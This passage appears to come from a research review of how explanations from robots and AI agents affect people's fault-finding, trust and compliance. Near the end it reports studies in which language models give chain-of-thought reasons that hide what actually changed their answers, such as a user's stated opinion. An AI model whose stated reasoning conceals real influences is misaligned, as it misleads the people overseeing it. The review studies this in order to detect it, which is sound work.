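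The hospital robot shows how different the two can be. Because of the forgotten mark on its map, the robot would avoid the short corridor even if the floor were dry. A counterfactual state explanation based on its real policy would show the nurse that drying the floor would not change this, so the wet floor was not the real reason. The justification and the outcome explanation both missed this fault. But changing the wetness of the floor would not reveal that the robot had failed to allow for the slow fire doors.

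### Review procedures and robots that need help

The procedure may explain part of the success in Space Invaders. Participants answered the same question about every screenshot and saw a chart totaling their answers, and several said the chart changed their minds. The people who studied ACTER's crashes had no comparable routine.

There is separate evidence that such routines help. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) is a standard series of steps for assessing an AI system, which its designers adapted from debriefings that organisations have used for decades. Khanna and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. According to *How Far Are We?* (2023), which applied a version of the steps to ChatGPT's mistakes, they found that it helped people identify significantly more faults, and more precisely. This result doesn't show whether outcome explanations work better than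 justifications, but it suggests that when an explanation does poorly in an experiment, part of the reason may be that people had little guidance in using it.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, address the more practical problem of helping a person rescue a stuck robot. An earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), describes an experiment with a robot that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The experiment compared "action-based" explanations, which focus on the action that failed, with "context-based" ones, which include the circumstances. For the hospital robot, an action-based explanation might be "I could not open the door", and a context-based one might be "I could not open the door because a bed is blocking it". A neural network generated the explanations, using a method adapted from the one Ehsan and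 colleagues used for Frogger.

The researchers measured whether non-experts understood the diagnosis and picked the right remedy. People who saw context-based explanations picked the right remedy significantly more often than those who saw action-based explanations or the baseline.

But the participants did not have to discover that something was wrong, because the explanation already identified the failure. The robot had also failed to carry out its plan, whereas a robot with the wrong weight carries out a bad plan without error. Like a justification, a context-based explanation reports a belief about the situation, but it explains why an action failed, not why the robot chose it. No group in the experiment saw the outcomes of alternative actions.

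### Evidence against a wrong prediction

People may keep to a wrong answer even after an explanation has pointed out the problem. Da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025) found this in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, which tested explanations from a program that watches agents and predicts their goals. In the scenarios, three planetary rovers with different abilities collect rock and soil samples. The program estimates how likely each of six possible missions is from the first nine to eleven actions.

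The researchers compared two explanations of the program's predictions. An "impact" explanation gives the most likely missions and the actions that most increased their probabilities. A "critique" explanation adds a check of whether the rovers' actions make sense for each mission. In one example, the program gave missions 2 and 6 the highest probabilities, 23.7% and 22.5%. According to the critique, a rover had just driven to a place useful for collecting two soil samples that neither mission required, and everything the rovers had done so far was useful for missions 1 and 4.

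The critique came from a separate model of what each mission requires, so it could expose errors that the prediction program would have repeated. This is like checking the hospital robot's forecast against an independent simulator.

After exclusions, 141 people completed the study. One group saw impact explanations, another saw critiques, and a third saw both in turn. Everyone worked through three scenarios, in which the program had correctly predicted both true missions, only one, or neither. They rated how likely each mission was on a scale from 1 to 7, first on their own, then after seeing the prediction, and again after each explanation. The table gives the average ratings of the true missions, so higher is better.

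| Program's prediction | Critique group, prediction only → with critique | Group with both, prediction only → with critique |
|---|---|---|
| Both missions right | 5.09 → 5.56 | 5.43 → 5.80 |
| One mission right | 4.60 → 4.98 | 4.90 → 5.26 |
| Neither mission right | 4.23 → 4.23 | 4.61 → 4.79 |

Critiques helped when the program was at least partly right, but made no significant difference when it was completely wrong. They didn't significantly lower people's ratings of the false missions in any scenario, or reduce how closely people's rankings agreed with the program's. Impact explanations had no significant effect on any of these measures.

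The critique helped most when the prediction was correct, even though it then added only one sentence to the impact explanation, saying roughly that all the actions contributed to the predicted missions. People accepted that reassurance but mostly ignored the more detailed objections to wrong predictions, which is the opposite of what someone looking for errors would want.

Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues suggest that their critiques may not have been critical enough or that the paid online participants may not have been engaged enough. Some evidence supports the second explanation. For each extra minute that people spent on a critique, their rating of the true missions was about 0.2 points higher. But the researchers did not control how long people spent, so people who were already good at the task may also have read more carefully.

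Another possible reason is that participants saw the program's prediction before they saw any evidence against it. Le, Miller and colleagues found a benefit from showing evidence for and against each option in an experiment where the system made no recommendation. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but it would be worth testing whether the critiques work better when people read them before seeing the prediction.

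The explanations in the rover study gave evidence for a conclusion about what other agents wanted. They were neither outcome explanations nor justifications of an agent's action. The study is still relevant because an explanation must both contain the information that exposes an error and get people to act on it, and the study separates these two requirements. For example, a clock can prove the hospital robot's forecast wrong, but that won't help if the nurse trusts the robot more than the clock.

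### The comparison that is missing

The table below lists what differed between the groups in the main experiments, and what was wrong with the agent.

| Experiment | What differed | What was wrong | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amitai and colleagues | COViz, reward decomposition, both or neither | Nothing | Infer what the agent values |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | Verbal comparison of routes, Q-values, coloured map or nothing | Nothing | Predict the agent's route |
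| Gajcin and Dusparic | Whether the explanation included the better action | Crashes by an imperfect policy | Find and correct the action |
| Olson and colleagues | Generated or recorded screens | A planted blind spot | Identify the agent and its fault |
| Khanna and colleagues | Whether people followed a review procedure | Faults in an AI system | Find the faults |
| *Explainable AI for System Failures* | Action-based explanation, context-based explanation or baseline | A robot failed to complete an action | Understand the failure and choose a remedy |
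| Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues | Prediction only, impact explanation or critique | Wrong predictions in some scenarios | Rate how likely each goal is |

None of these experiments compares how well two groups find a planted fault when one group gets an outcome explanation and the other gets a justification of the same decision. There appears to be no published experiment that does. Any claim that one kind of explanation exposes errors better than the other therefore rests on arguments about what each contains.

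In a fair experiment, participants would review a series of the hospital robot's trips, and the researchers would plant a fault in some of them. One group would receive justifications, one outcome explanations, one both, and one neither. Without the last group, the researchers could not tell whether the explanations helped at all.

The choice of faults could easily determine the result. A false belief about the floor would favour justifications, and a wrong weight on slipping would favour outcome explanations. The researchers would need to plant both, along with wrong predictions, missed options and unfaithful reports, and give the results for each separately. They would also need to include trips without a fault, because otherwise a participant who always said that something was wrong would get a perfect score.

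Participants would need a way to check what they heard, such as a clock, a view of the floor and the hospital's own figure for the cost of a slip. They should also have to say what the fault was, because an engineer who hears only that "something is wrong with the robot" can't know whether to dry the sensor or change the weight. The researchers would also have to decide how much information each explanation could include. If the justification gave much more information than the outcome explanation, better results with it might only show that more information helps.

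The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose 50% of people found a fault using one kind of explanation and 70% using the other, and each person judged a single trip. The researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asking each person about several trips would reduce the number needed, but not proportionally, because someone who spots one fault is more likely to spot the next.

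## Surveys and experiments on preference, trust and compliance

Several researchers have also compared explanations by how much people like them, how much people then trust the agent, and whether they follow its advice. Designers need to know this because people may not read an explanation they dislike. The results are easy to misread, though. If the nurse trusts the hospital robot more after hearing an explanation, that is an improvement only if she trusted it too little before.

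### Explaining a car by its purpose

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a blue car had done in short animations. Each person watched seven animations from a set of 14. One question asked about purpose, meaning why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal. A second asked how the scene had influenced the car, and a third asked what changes to the scene would have made the car act differently. A separate group of 382 people rated how satisfying, complete and detailed the explanations were, with five to seven people rating each one.

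Answers about purpose and answers about causes scored about equally well, and both scored slightly higher than answers about a changed scene. The changed-scene answers scored lower even though they were the longest on average and longer answers generally did better. Whichever question the writer had answered, raters gave higher marks to explanations that they thought mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This perception was the best single predictor of both quality and trust. It made no difference whether the researchers had told the writers that the car drove itself.

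People therefore seem to like explanations that cite goals, as justifications do. But the study is not evidence that they like outcome explanations less, because the third question asked for a counterfactual state explanation, which changes the situation, as in "If the pedestrians were not crossing, the car would not have stopped". Gyevnar and colleagues contrast this with an outcome explanation, "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians", which changes the car's action and hints at its purpose. They expected people who think of the car as an agent to be less satisfied with the state explanation.

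Some writers gave outcomes anyway. One answered the third question by saying that the car could have kept going, "maybe hitting the people walking", and this answer averaged 2.13 out of 5. Another answer to the same question, about what the car could have done if there had been no pedestrians, got 4.33. The researchers chose these examples to show a range of scores, so the gap between them proves little, but they do show that the lowest-rated group of answers mixed two kinds of explanation.

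Earlier experiments had favoured explanations that describe how a different situation would have changed the decision. In one that Gyevnar and colleagues describe, Celar and Byrne showed participants an algorithm's decisions about whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied when told that the person would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol than when told that five units had put the person over it. Because the algorithm sorts people into two classes rather than pursuing a goal, changing one of its inputs is a natural way to explain its decisions. The result doesn't show how people would respond to being told what an agent's other options would have led to.

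For trust, raters said how far they agreed that an explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the self-driving car". This is close to a question about appropriate reliance, but nobody checked whether the raters could in fact judge this. The advantage of purposes and causes over changed scenes was less than half as large on this question as on quality, and for purposes it could have been due to chance. It is also unclear what the raters would have been trusting, because the car was an animation and the people who wrote the explanations had only watched it and guessed at its reasons. Raters had no way to check whether a convincing guess was right. A similar doubt applies to the small rise in trust after people read CEMA's explanations of simulated driving.

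### Preferences that describe outcomes

Justifications can cite goals, beliefs or preferences, and people may not care equally about all of them. Winikoff and Sidorenko (*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, 2023) asked participants to imagine that a phone assistant called SAM buys them a bus ticket home without asking, although they usually walk or cycle. Participants read five explanations of the purchase in random order, then rated and ranked them.

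The explanations combined four ingredients. The beliefs were that money was available but a bicycle was not. The desire was to let the user catch the bus. The link was that SAM needed to buy a ticket so that the user could catch the bus. The valuing, a preference between options, was for the bus over walking, because the bus would get the user home faster and SAM believed speed mattered most to the user.

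People ranked the explanation that combined beliefs with the valuing highest. The valuing alone tied for second with the explanation that had all four ingredients, and the two explanations without the valuing came last. In a statistical model of the rankings, including the valuing multiplied the odds that people preferred an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3, and including the desire multiplied them by 1.7. Including the link cut the odds by about two thirds, but it appeared only in the explanation with all four ingredients, which was the longest, so people may have objected to the length. They didn't always prefer shorter explanations, since they ranked beliefs plus the valuing above the valuing alone.

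The popular ingredient compares how long two options take and then states which difference matters, so it is partly an outcome explanation and not a bare preference. The equivalent for the hospital robot would be "the long corridor carries less risk of a slip than the short one, and I believe that safety matters most to the hospital", which is more informative than "I prefer the long corridor to the short one". The survey is good evidence for including the trade-off in a justification, but it doesn't show that people would like a preference that only restates the choice as much.

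Winikoff and Sidorenko measured trust by asking people how much they agreed that they trusted SAM because it could give them relevant reasons for what it did. This is a leading question, and people answered it after seeing all five explanations, so we can't tell from their answers which explanation led them to trust SAM. Trust in SAM depended partly on the person, since it had a correlation of 0.46 with general trust in technology, which the survey also measured (n = 74).

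The scenario does not establish whether SAM deserved to be trusted. Someone who walks home for the exercise would learn from the valuing that SAM had misjudged what she wanted. The best explanation in the survey would then give her a good reason to trust SAM less, though she might still rank it first.

### Liking the less useful display

In the second of the highway studies by Amitai and colleagues, 49 people used three displays and then ranked them. The COViz video came first for 28 of them (57%). The combination of COViz and reward bars came last for 26 (53%), although it had helped people identify the agents' preferences more often than either display alone. If people had ranked at random, about a third would have put any given display first, and about a third would have put it last.

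Participants' comments give some idea why. One wrote that "video is always easy for me to comprehend", another that the graph was "more efficient", and a third that the combination was "too confusing for me". The combination included everything in the other two displays, so people who disliked it were objecting to the effort of reading it rather than to missing information. It also always came last, when people had already done the task twice and may have been tired.

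Satisfaction ratings didn't reflect the difference in usefulness either. In the first study, where each person saw only one type of display, average satisfaction was 4.90 out of 7 for COViz, 5.06 for reward bars and 5.29 for the combination. People who saw the car driving with no explanation gave the highest average rating, 5.40, but the fewest correct answers. These differences in ratings could be due to chance, but they give no sign that people noticed which display was helping them.

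A hospital that let its nurses vote on the robot's display might therefore choose the less useful one. Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing the information in stages and letting users control how much they see at once. This might keep the benefit of the combination without putting people off, but they haven't tested it. They also didn't ask about trust. The agents had no faults, so the rankings can't show whether people would like a display less if it exposed a mistake.

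### Believing the explanation

Trust in an explanation is different from trust in the agent that gives it. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people how much they trusted a robot's explanation to be correct. The robot crosses a grid, and its explanation can cover every move or only the moves at "critical" squares, where the choice of move makes a large difference.

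To find those squares, the program calculates a score for each possible move *a* from each square *s*:

ω(*s*, *a*) = Σ δ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × ρ(*s′*).

Here δ is the probability that the robot ends up in square *s′*, and ρ is the expected distance from there to its destination. In the published example, the robot has a 90% chance of moving as intended and a 10% chance of staying where it is. From one square, going east scores 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666, or about 5.67, and going south scores 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666, or about 9.67. A square is critical if the gap between the scores exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. The threshold here is zero, so the gap of 4 makes this square critical. The gap is also the basis for the explanation "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." Another possible reason is flexibility, since going east leaves four options at later critical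 squares and going south leaves two.

Participants looked at three maps, each with seven variants of the explanation, from none to a list of the critical moves with both reasons, "shortest route" and "most flexible future route". Adding "shortest route" to a bare statement of the move significantly increased trust that the explanation was correct, while adding the other reason made almost no difference. People also trusted a list of every move more than a list of only the critical ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full list seemed better supported, although it was not.

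The "shortest route" sentence is close to an outcome explanation because it justifies a move by comparing where it leads with where the other moves lead. It doesn't give the lengths of the other routes, but a participant could have worked them out by counting squares on the map. Flexibility is much harder to check, which may be another reason why mentioning it earned so little trust.

Every route in this study was optimal, so the trust was warranted, but nobody had to judge a false claim. If the robot had called a longer route the shortest, some participants might have counted the squares, and others might have believed the robot just because it gave a reason. The study can't separate these two groups.

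### Drones that advise treasure hunters

Luebbers and colleagues measured what people do when an agent gives them advice, which none of the studies above did. In their experiment, 91 people searched a maze for buried treasure in a computer game while a team of simulated drones advised them where to go. The maze had 18 by 27 squares and 25 treasures, and each of the two rounds lasted 60 turns. On each turn, a player could move one square or dig. The drones flew over the maze with imperfect treasure detectors, updated the probability that each square held a treasure, and drew a recommended path on the player's screen. Players earned five cents per treasure, so they had a reason to care whether the advice was good.

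The drones gave an explanation only when their advice was likely to surprise the player. The program assumed that the player still expected to follow the last path the drones had explained, and compared that path with the new one. It estimated the value of an explanation as

V = max(w₁D, w₂T, w₃D + w₄T).

D is the difference between the drones' expected reward from the new path and the reward the player presumably expects from the old one. T counts the squares that lie on only one of the two paths, with squares near the player counting for more. The designers tune the four weights, and the drones explain themselves when V is greater than the penalty for interrupting the player. Under this rule, the hospital robot would say nothing on most trips but would explain itself when it left its usual corridor.

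Luebbers and colleagues first tested this timing on ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction, who watched recorded games and rated how useful an explanation would be at each point. They gave the chosen moments an average of 4.16 out of 5, against 2.74 for moments at regular intervals and 2.34 for every turn. All the explanations in the main experiment followed this timing, so its results concern the content of the explanations.

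Players saw one of four kinds of explanation or none:

- the total number of treasures they could expect to find by following the new path and the old one
- the number of moves they could expect to make before finding a treasure on each path
- a map of the probability of treasure across the whole maze, switching between the old and new estimates
- the old and new probabilities at only the two squares where the paths ended

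The researchers call all four justifications, but judging by their content, the first two are outcome explanations. The last two show the evidence behind the advice, so they are closer to justifications in the sense of citing an agent's beliefs. The two types overlap, since the probability that a square holds treasure is also a forecast of what will happen if someone digs there.

| | Expected results of the two paths | Evidence behind the two paths | No explanation |
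|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| The same, on turns that called for an explanation | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move, on turns that called for an explanation | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Perceived intelligence of the drones (out of 7) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 |

People who saw expected results followed the advice significantly more often than either of the other groups and found significantly more treasure. But they trusted the drones significantly less than people who saw the evidence, and thought them less intelligent. These ratings come from only 80 of the players, because the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or seemed to be clicking at random. Neither group that saw explanations differed significantly from the group without them on either rating, so the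 experiment doesn't show whether the evidence raised trust or the expected results lowered it.

Compliance and trust moved in opposite directions here, so a designer who measured only one would pick the wrong explanation for improving the other. Luebbers and colleagues think a comparison of results persuades people because it leaves them little to question, while evidence makes the system seem more open. Another possibility is that players easily remember a forecast and easily fall short of it. A player who had read that the new path would lead to twelve treasures but finished with nine might reasonably rate the drones as unreliable, whereas the maps of probabilities did not predict a specific total.

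The program predicted the total number of treasures with a rule of thumb that combined the odds on the recommended path with the uncertainty left in the whole map. The message giving this prediction produced the highest compliance, 85%, although the prediction was approximate and people had no way to check it when they decided.

The two kinds of message also differed in form. Players read the expected results as a sentence, but saw the evidence as numbers or colours on a map that switched every 1.5 seconds between the old and new estimates. Luebbers and colleagues interpreted the longer decision times in the evidence groups as more deliberate thinking, but players may have spent some of the extra 1.2 seconds waiting for the map to change.

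### Good advice and bad advice

Players who took the drones' advice more often found more treasures (a correlation of 0.77), so those who complied most were mostly right to rely on it. The low trust of the group that saw expected results seems mistaken, since that group did best with the drones' help.

Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same messages could lead people to rely too much on a poor adviser. They recommend giving expected results when the robot is more competent than the person, and evidence when the person is more competent. This is a sensible inference, but they didn't test it, because every player had competent drones.

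A calculation with the hospital robot shows what the inference depends on. Suppose there are two corridors and the robot picks the better one on a share *q* of its trips. The nurse accepts its choice on a share *r* of the trips when it is right and a share *w* of the trips when it is wrong, and otherwise switches it to the other corridor. The share of deliveries that go by the better corridor is then

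*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*).

If an explanation raises both *r* and *w* by ten percentage points, this share changes by 10 × (2*q* − 1) points. That means six more deliveries in every hundred go by the better corridor if the robot is right 80% of the time, and two fewer if it is right 40% of the time. An explanation that is equally persuasive for good and bad advice therefore helps when the robot is usually right and does harm when it is usually wrong, as the researchers fear.

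But the calculation also shows that their recommendation assumes evidence lowers *w*, or at least raises it less than an outcome explanation would. Otherwise, showing evidence wouldn't protect people from a poor adviser. The game may have included some cases that could test this, because even a competent drone with an imperfect detector must sometimes have sent players to dig up nothing. However, the results give compliance only for all advice together, so they don't show whether people who saw the evidence were better at picking out the bad suggestions or just followed all suggestions less often.

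Luebbers and colleagues also designed an augmented-reality display that switches between the two kinds of message. The display compares the expected results when the drone is confident in its guidance and shows the probabilities when it is not. This would work well if the drone's confidence matched its accuracy, but a drone with a faulty detector can be confident and wrong. The display would then show the more persuasive message when the person most needed to doubt the guidance.

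Two earlier experiments that they cite show how differently explanations can affect trust in a robot that makes mistakes. Correia and colleagues found that a robot could make people judge its failures less harshly by justifying them. That may be fair if the failure had a good excuse, but a robot that fails often could keep trust it no longer deserves in the same way. In the other experiment, by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, a robot assessed its own ability. Operators' trust then matched its ability more closely, and performance improved. This is nearer to what a hospital would want, since the nurse would learn when to use her button.

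### Full reasons, selected reasons and none

Justifications don't always increase trust either. Winikoff tested his method for BDI agents on people who read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping in a search and rescue operation, with three scenarios for each. One group got full justifications, with every relevant belief and goal. Another got contrastive ones, with only the reasons for choosing the action over one alternative, and a third got no explanation. Both kinds of explanation were justifications, so the experiment compares long and short ones but doesn't test outcome explanations.

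Winikoff analysed responses from 104 of 161 people, dropping 30 who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose short and long answers about trust didn't agree. People trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive justifications than with full ones, though only narrowly for the drone. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive justifications was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.33 and 3.5 without explanations. The medians for full justifications were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which machine.

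Neither full nor contrastive justifications differed significantly from no explanation in their effect on trust. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust, but his test doesn't establish this. The evidence is firmer on whether people believed the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full justification were significantly less likely to believe this than people who read no explanation. Contrastive justifications did not have this effect.

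One of those two scenarios involved the drone, which had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station when its battery was low. The full justification listed the low battery, the drone's goal of supporting the rescue, its distance from the charger and the absence of new requests. Winikoff suspects that full explanations may be too long or too complex. This one may also have given people something to disagree with, since a reader who sees the goal of supporting the rescue next to a decision to leave may start to wonder about the rescuer. If so, the drop in confidence was a sign that people were examining the decision, and a hospital might welcome it.

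People preferred the contrastive version in the first two scenarios and the full version in the next two, and had no clear preference in the last two. They seem to have preferred the full version when the contrastive one left out the most useful reason. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the program compared this with tossing it in the air, so the contrastive answer was only "I did this because I have a spatula" and didn't mention that the first side was ready. In the charging scenario, the program compared flying to the charger with charging, so the contrastive answer gave only the reason that the drone was not yet at the station, not that its battery was low. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative, which would avoid both problems.

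The wording of the last two scenarios tested, apparently by accident, whether participants would notice an error. In both, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation in the paper's appendix gives its task as guiding the rescuer. The contrastive explanations don't mention a task. If participants saw this wording, careful readers of the full explanation should have noticed that the stated goal was wrong. Yet participants rated the quality of the full explanations about as highly as that of the contrastive ones, with no significant difference. With only about 35 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and some readers may have taken "guide" loosely. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will check the goal an agent states.

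Winikoff describes both machines as trustworthy. If so, the contrastive justifications had a good effect, because they brought trust closer to the level the machines warranted. The same effect would have been harmful with a faulty machine, especially if the contrastive version left out the belief behind the fault. However, Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations helped people assign accountability for a collision or near miss. People who received them did this significantly better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, though they understood the car no better.

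Explanations can also make people less willing to take advice. Winikoff reports that in a 2019 study by Kaptein and colleagues of a health-support application for children with type 1 diabetes, participants who received explanations were less likely to follow the system's recommendations. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the explanations may have told people things they already knew. Even clear and accurate explanations did harm if they led participants to reject recommendations that were good for the children's health, but participants would have been right to decline any that were unsuitable. The overall rate of uptake can't distinguish between these cases.

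## Stated reasons and rerun actions in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, over several steps. Anyone can get a justification from it without a special method by asking why it acted, but the fluent answer may be wrong. Developers can also get an outcome explanation by changing one of the agent's steps and running the rest of the task again.

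### Why a stated reason is not a record

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every next token from the text so far, and the software picks one. An agent's action is also text, such as a command that a booking system carries out. If someone asks why the agent issued the command, the model generates its answer in the same way, from the conversation plus the new question. The answer may be correct, but the model doesn't look it up in a record of what caused the command. Winikoff's method, by contrast, reads beliefs and preferences from a BDI agent's program. The model's answer is closer to the rationales that Ehsan and colleagues generated for Frogger, except that one model produces both the action and the explanation.

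Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The model uses this text when it generates the answer or action, so the reasoning can be part of the cause. But something else in the prompt can affect the result without being given as a reason.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give an example from the model gpt-oss-120b. A woman ate the last doughnut, although her husband had said he would have it in the morning. She asks whether that was a big deal and says she thinks it wasn't. The model answers "no", but it answers "yes" when her opinion is left out of the prompt. The reasoning printed in the paper mentions her opinion only in passing, although Hase and Potts write that it doesn't mention it. The model's stated reason is that the offence was minor, and a reader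 would not learn from the reasoning that her opinion had changed the answer.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict how the model would answer a changed question, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested it with yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicted the model's answer to the new version. They then made predictions with the explanation also shown.

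Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 (100 questions for each of seven kinds of change), which could easily be due to chance. Confidence rose much more than the improvement justified. Some of that rise may have come from practice, since no group made a second round of predictions without explanations.

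People did worst when the new question changed an assumption. One such change turned "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" into a question about what a president would do if France had no king. Accuracy on these questions was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations often didn't cover the condition that had changed, and sometimes they contained a plausible detail that misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers' work dangerous.

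Language models given the same prediction task gained much more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may have come from the models guessing more often, because they first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. On the questions people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Since guesses on yes-or-no questions can match half the time by luck, a model's score is a poor substitute for a test with people. The same caution applies to AXIS, whose driving explanations were scored only by a language model.

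Hase and Potts train models to do better on this test. They add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model reads both and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Training then favours the rewritten reasoning over the original.

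To score the result, they combine two rates:

G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

A model that always attributed answers to the cue would detect every influenced answer but wrongly flag all the others, so its score would be zero. Training raised the score by about 35 percentage points. On one set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

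The improvement was much narrower than these figures suggest. When the changed questions were more varied, for example asking about "least" instead of "most", training raised prediction accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. For cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, training raised the score only from 53% to 57%. The models seem to have learned to report particular kinds of influence, so a supervisor could not assume that they would report others.

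### Flawed reasoning that people accept

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of somebody's behaviour, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had left the reasoning intact, removed a step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

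| Reasoning | Reported an error | Average trust | Missed the error and relied heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 | Does not apply |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 2.86 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 | 13.0% |

Here "relied heavily" means the participant rated either agreement or trust at 5 or more. Trust fell as detection rose, with a correlation of −0.45. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it averaged 3.12, close to the rating for intact reasoning.

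Omissions led to more misplaced reliance mainly because people overlooked them more often. Among participants who overlooked the error, about 45% relied heavily when a step was omitted, 47% when there was a contradiction and 39% when a detail was invented. Omissions also seem common in practice. Park and colleagues collected reasoning from six models and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of it, although another language model did most of the classifying.

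The correlation doesn't show that noticing an error lowered people's trust, because some participants may have disliked the verdict first and then looked for errors in the reasoning. The effect of wording is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. People reported errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely", but their trust hardly changed.

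All of these tests concern answers to questions, not actions. An agent's action can change its surroundings, and the result also depends on what the agent does next. Someone who can predict a model's answer may still not know what would have happened if an agent had sent a different command.

### Changing one step

Suppose the hospital uses a language-model agent to arrange deliveries. It reads a ward's request, looks up the medicine, chooses a storeroom and books the robot. A delivery succeeds if the right medicine arrives within 15 minutes. One day the agent chooses the east storeroom and the medicine arrives late. When an engineer asks why, the agent replies that the east storeroom was the nearest.

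The engineer then restores a test copy of the system to the moment before the choice. She makes the agent choose the west storeroom, lets it continue by itself, and repeats this 20 times. She also does 20 reruns with the east storeroom, in case the original failure was bad luck.

| Storeroom | Successful deliveries |
|---|---|
| East, as in the original run | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| West | 15 of 20 (75%) |

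The change raises the success rate by 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points. The choice of storeroom therefore almost certainly matters, though the engineer can't be sure how much. If she had compared the west storeroom only with the original failure, she would have credited the change with all 75 points, including the 30 she could have had without it.

These figures are an outcome explanation. They don't contradict the agent's stated reason, because the east storeroom may be the nearest and still have a broken lift on the way, but they don't show why the agent chose that storeroom.

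*CausalFlow* (2026) also replaces one step of a failed run and reruns everything after it, looking for the smallest changes that turn failure into success. *AgenTracer* (2025) takes its replacement actions from an "oracle", a source of correct guidance, and uses the reruns to find the decisive mistake. Its collection of more than 2,000 failed runs also includes errors that a program inserted. The replacement has to be chosen carefully. If the engineer's change included exact instructions for completing the delivery, it might rescue the run even if the original step was harmless.

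### DoVer and the trouble with reading logs

Without a rerun, a developer has to find the mistake in the agent's log or ask a language model to find it. On Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents, models identified the step that human annotators marked in 25.5% of cases in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

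Part of the difficulty comes from the annotators' labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5 found the marked step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

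Ma and colleagues therefore treat a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. Their system, DoVer, works in four stages:

1. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. A language model reads each attempt and suggests which step went wrong.
3. The model rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step.
4. The system restores the run to that point, makes the change and lets the agents continue, three times for each change.

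DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts the diagnosis as refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two reruns but make little progress, and fewer than two reruns succeed. If the agents make clear progress without succeeding, the diagnosis is partially validated. Most other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the new instruction.

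In one refuted case, the agents had to find a train's scheduled arrival time. According to the model's diagnosis, the web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. Telling the agent to open it again didn't help. In an inconclusive case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent could only scroll one page at a time.

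| Tasks | Failed at first | Changed reruns that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 26 of 28 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (research, all levels) | 26 of 29 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
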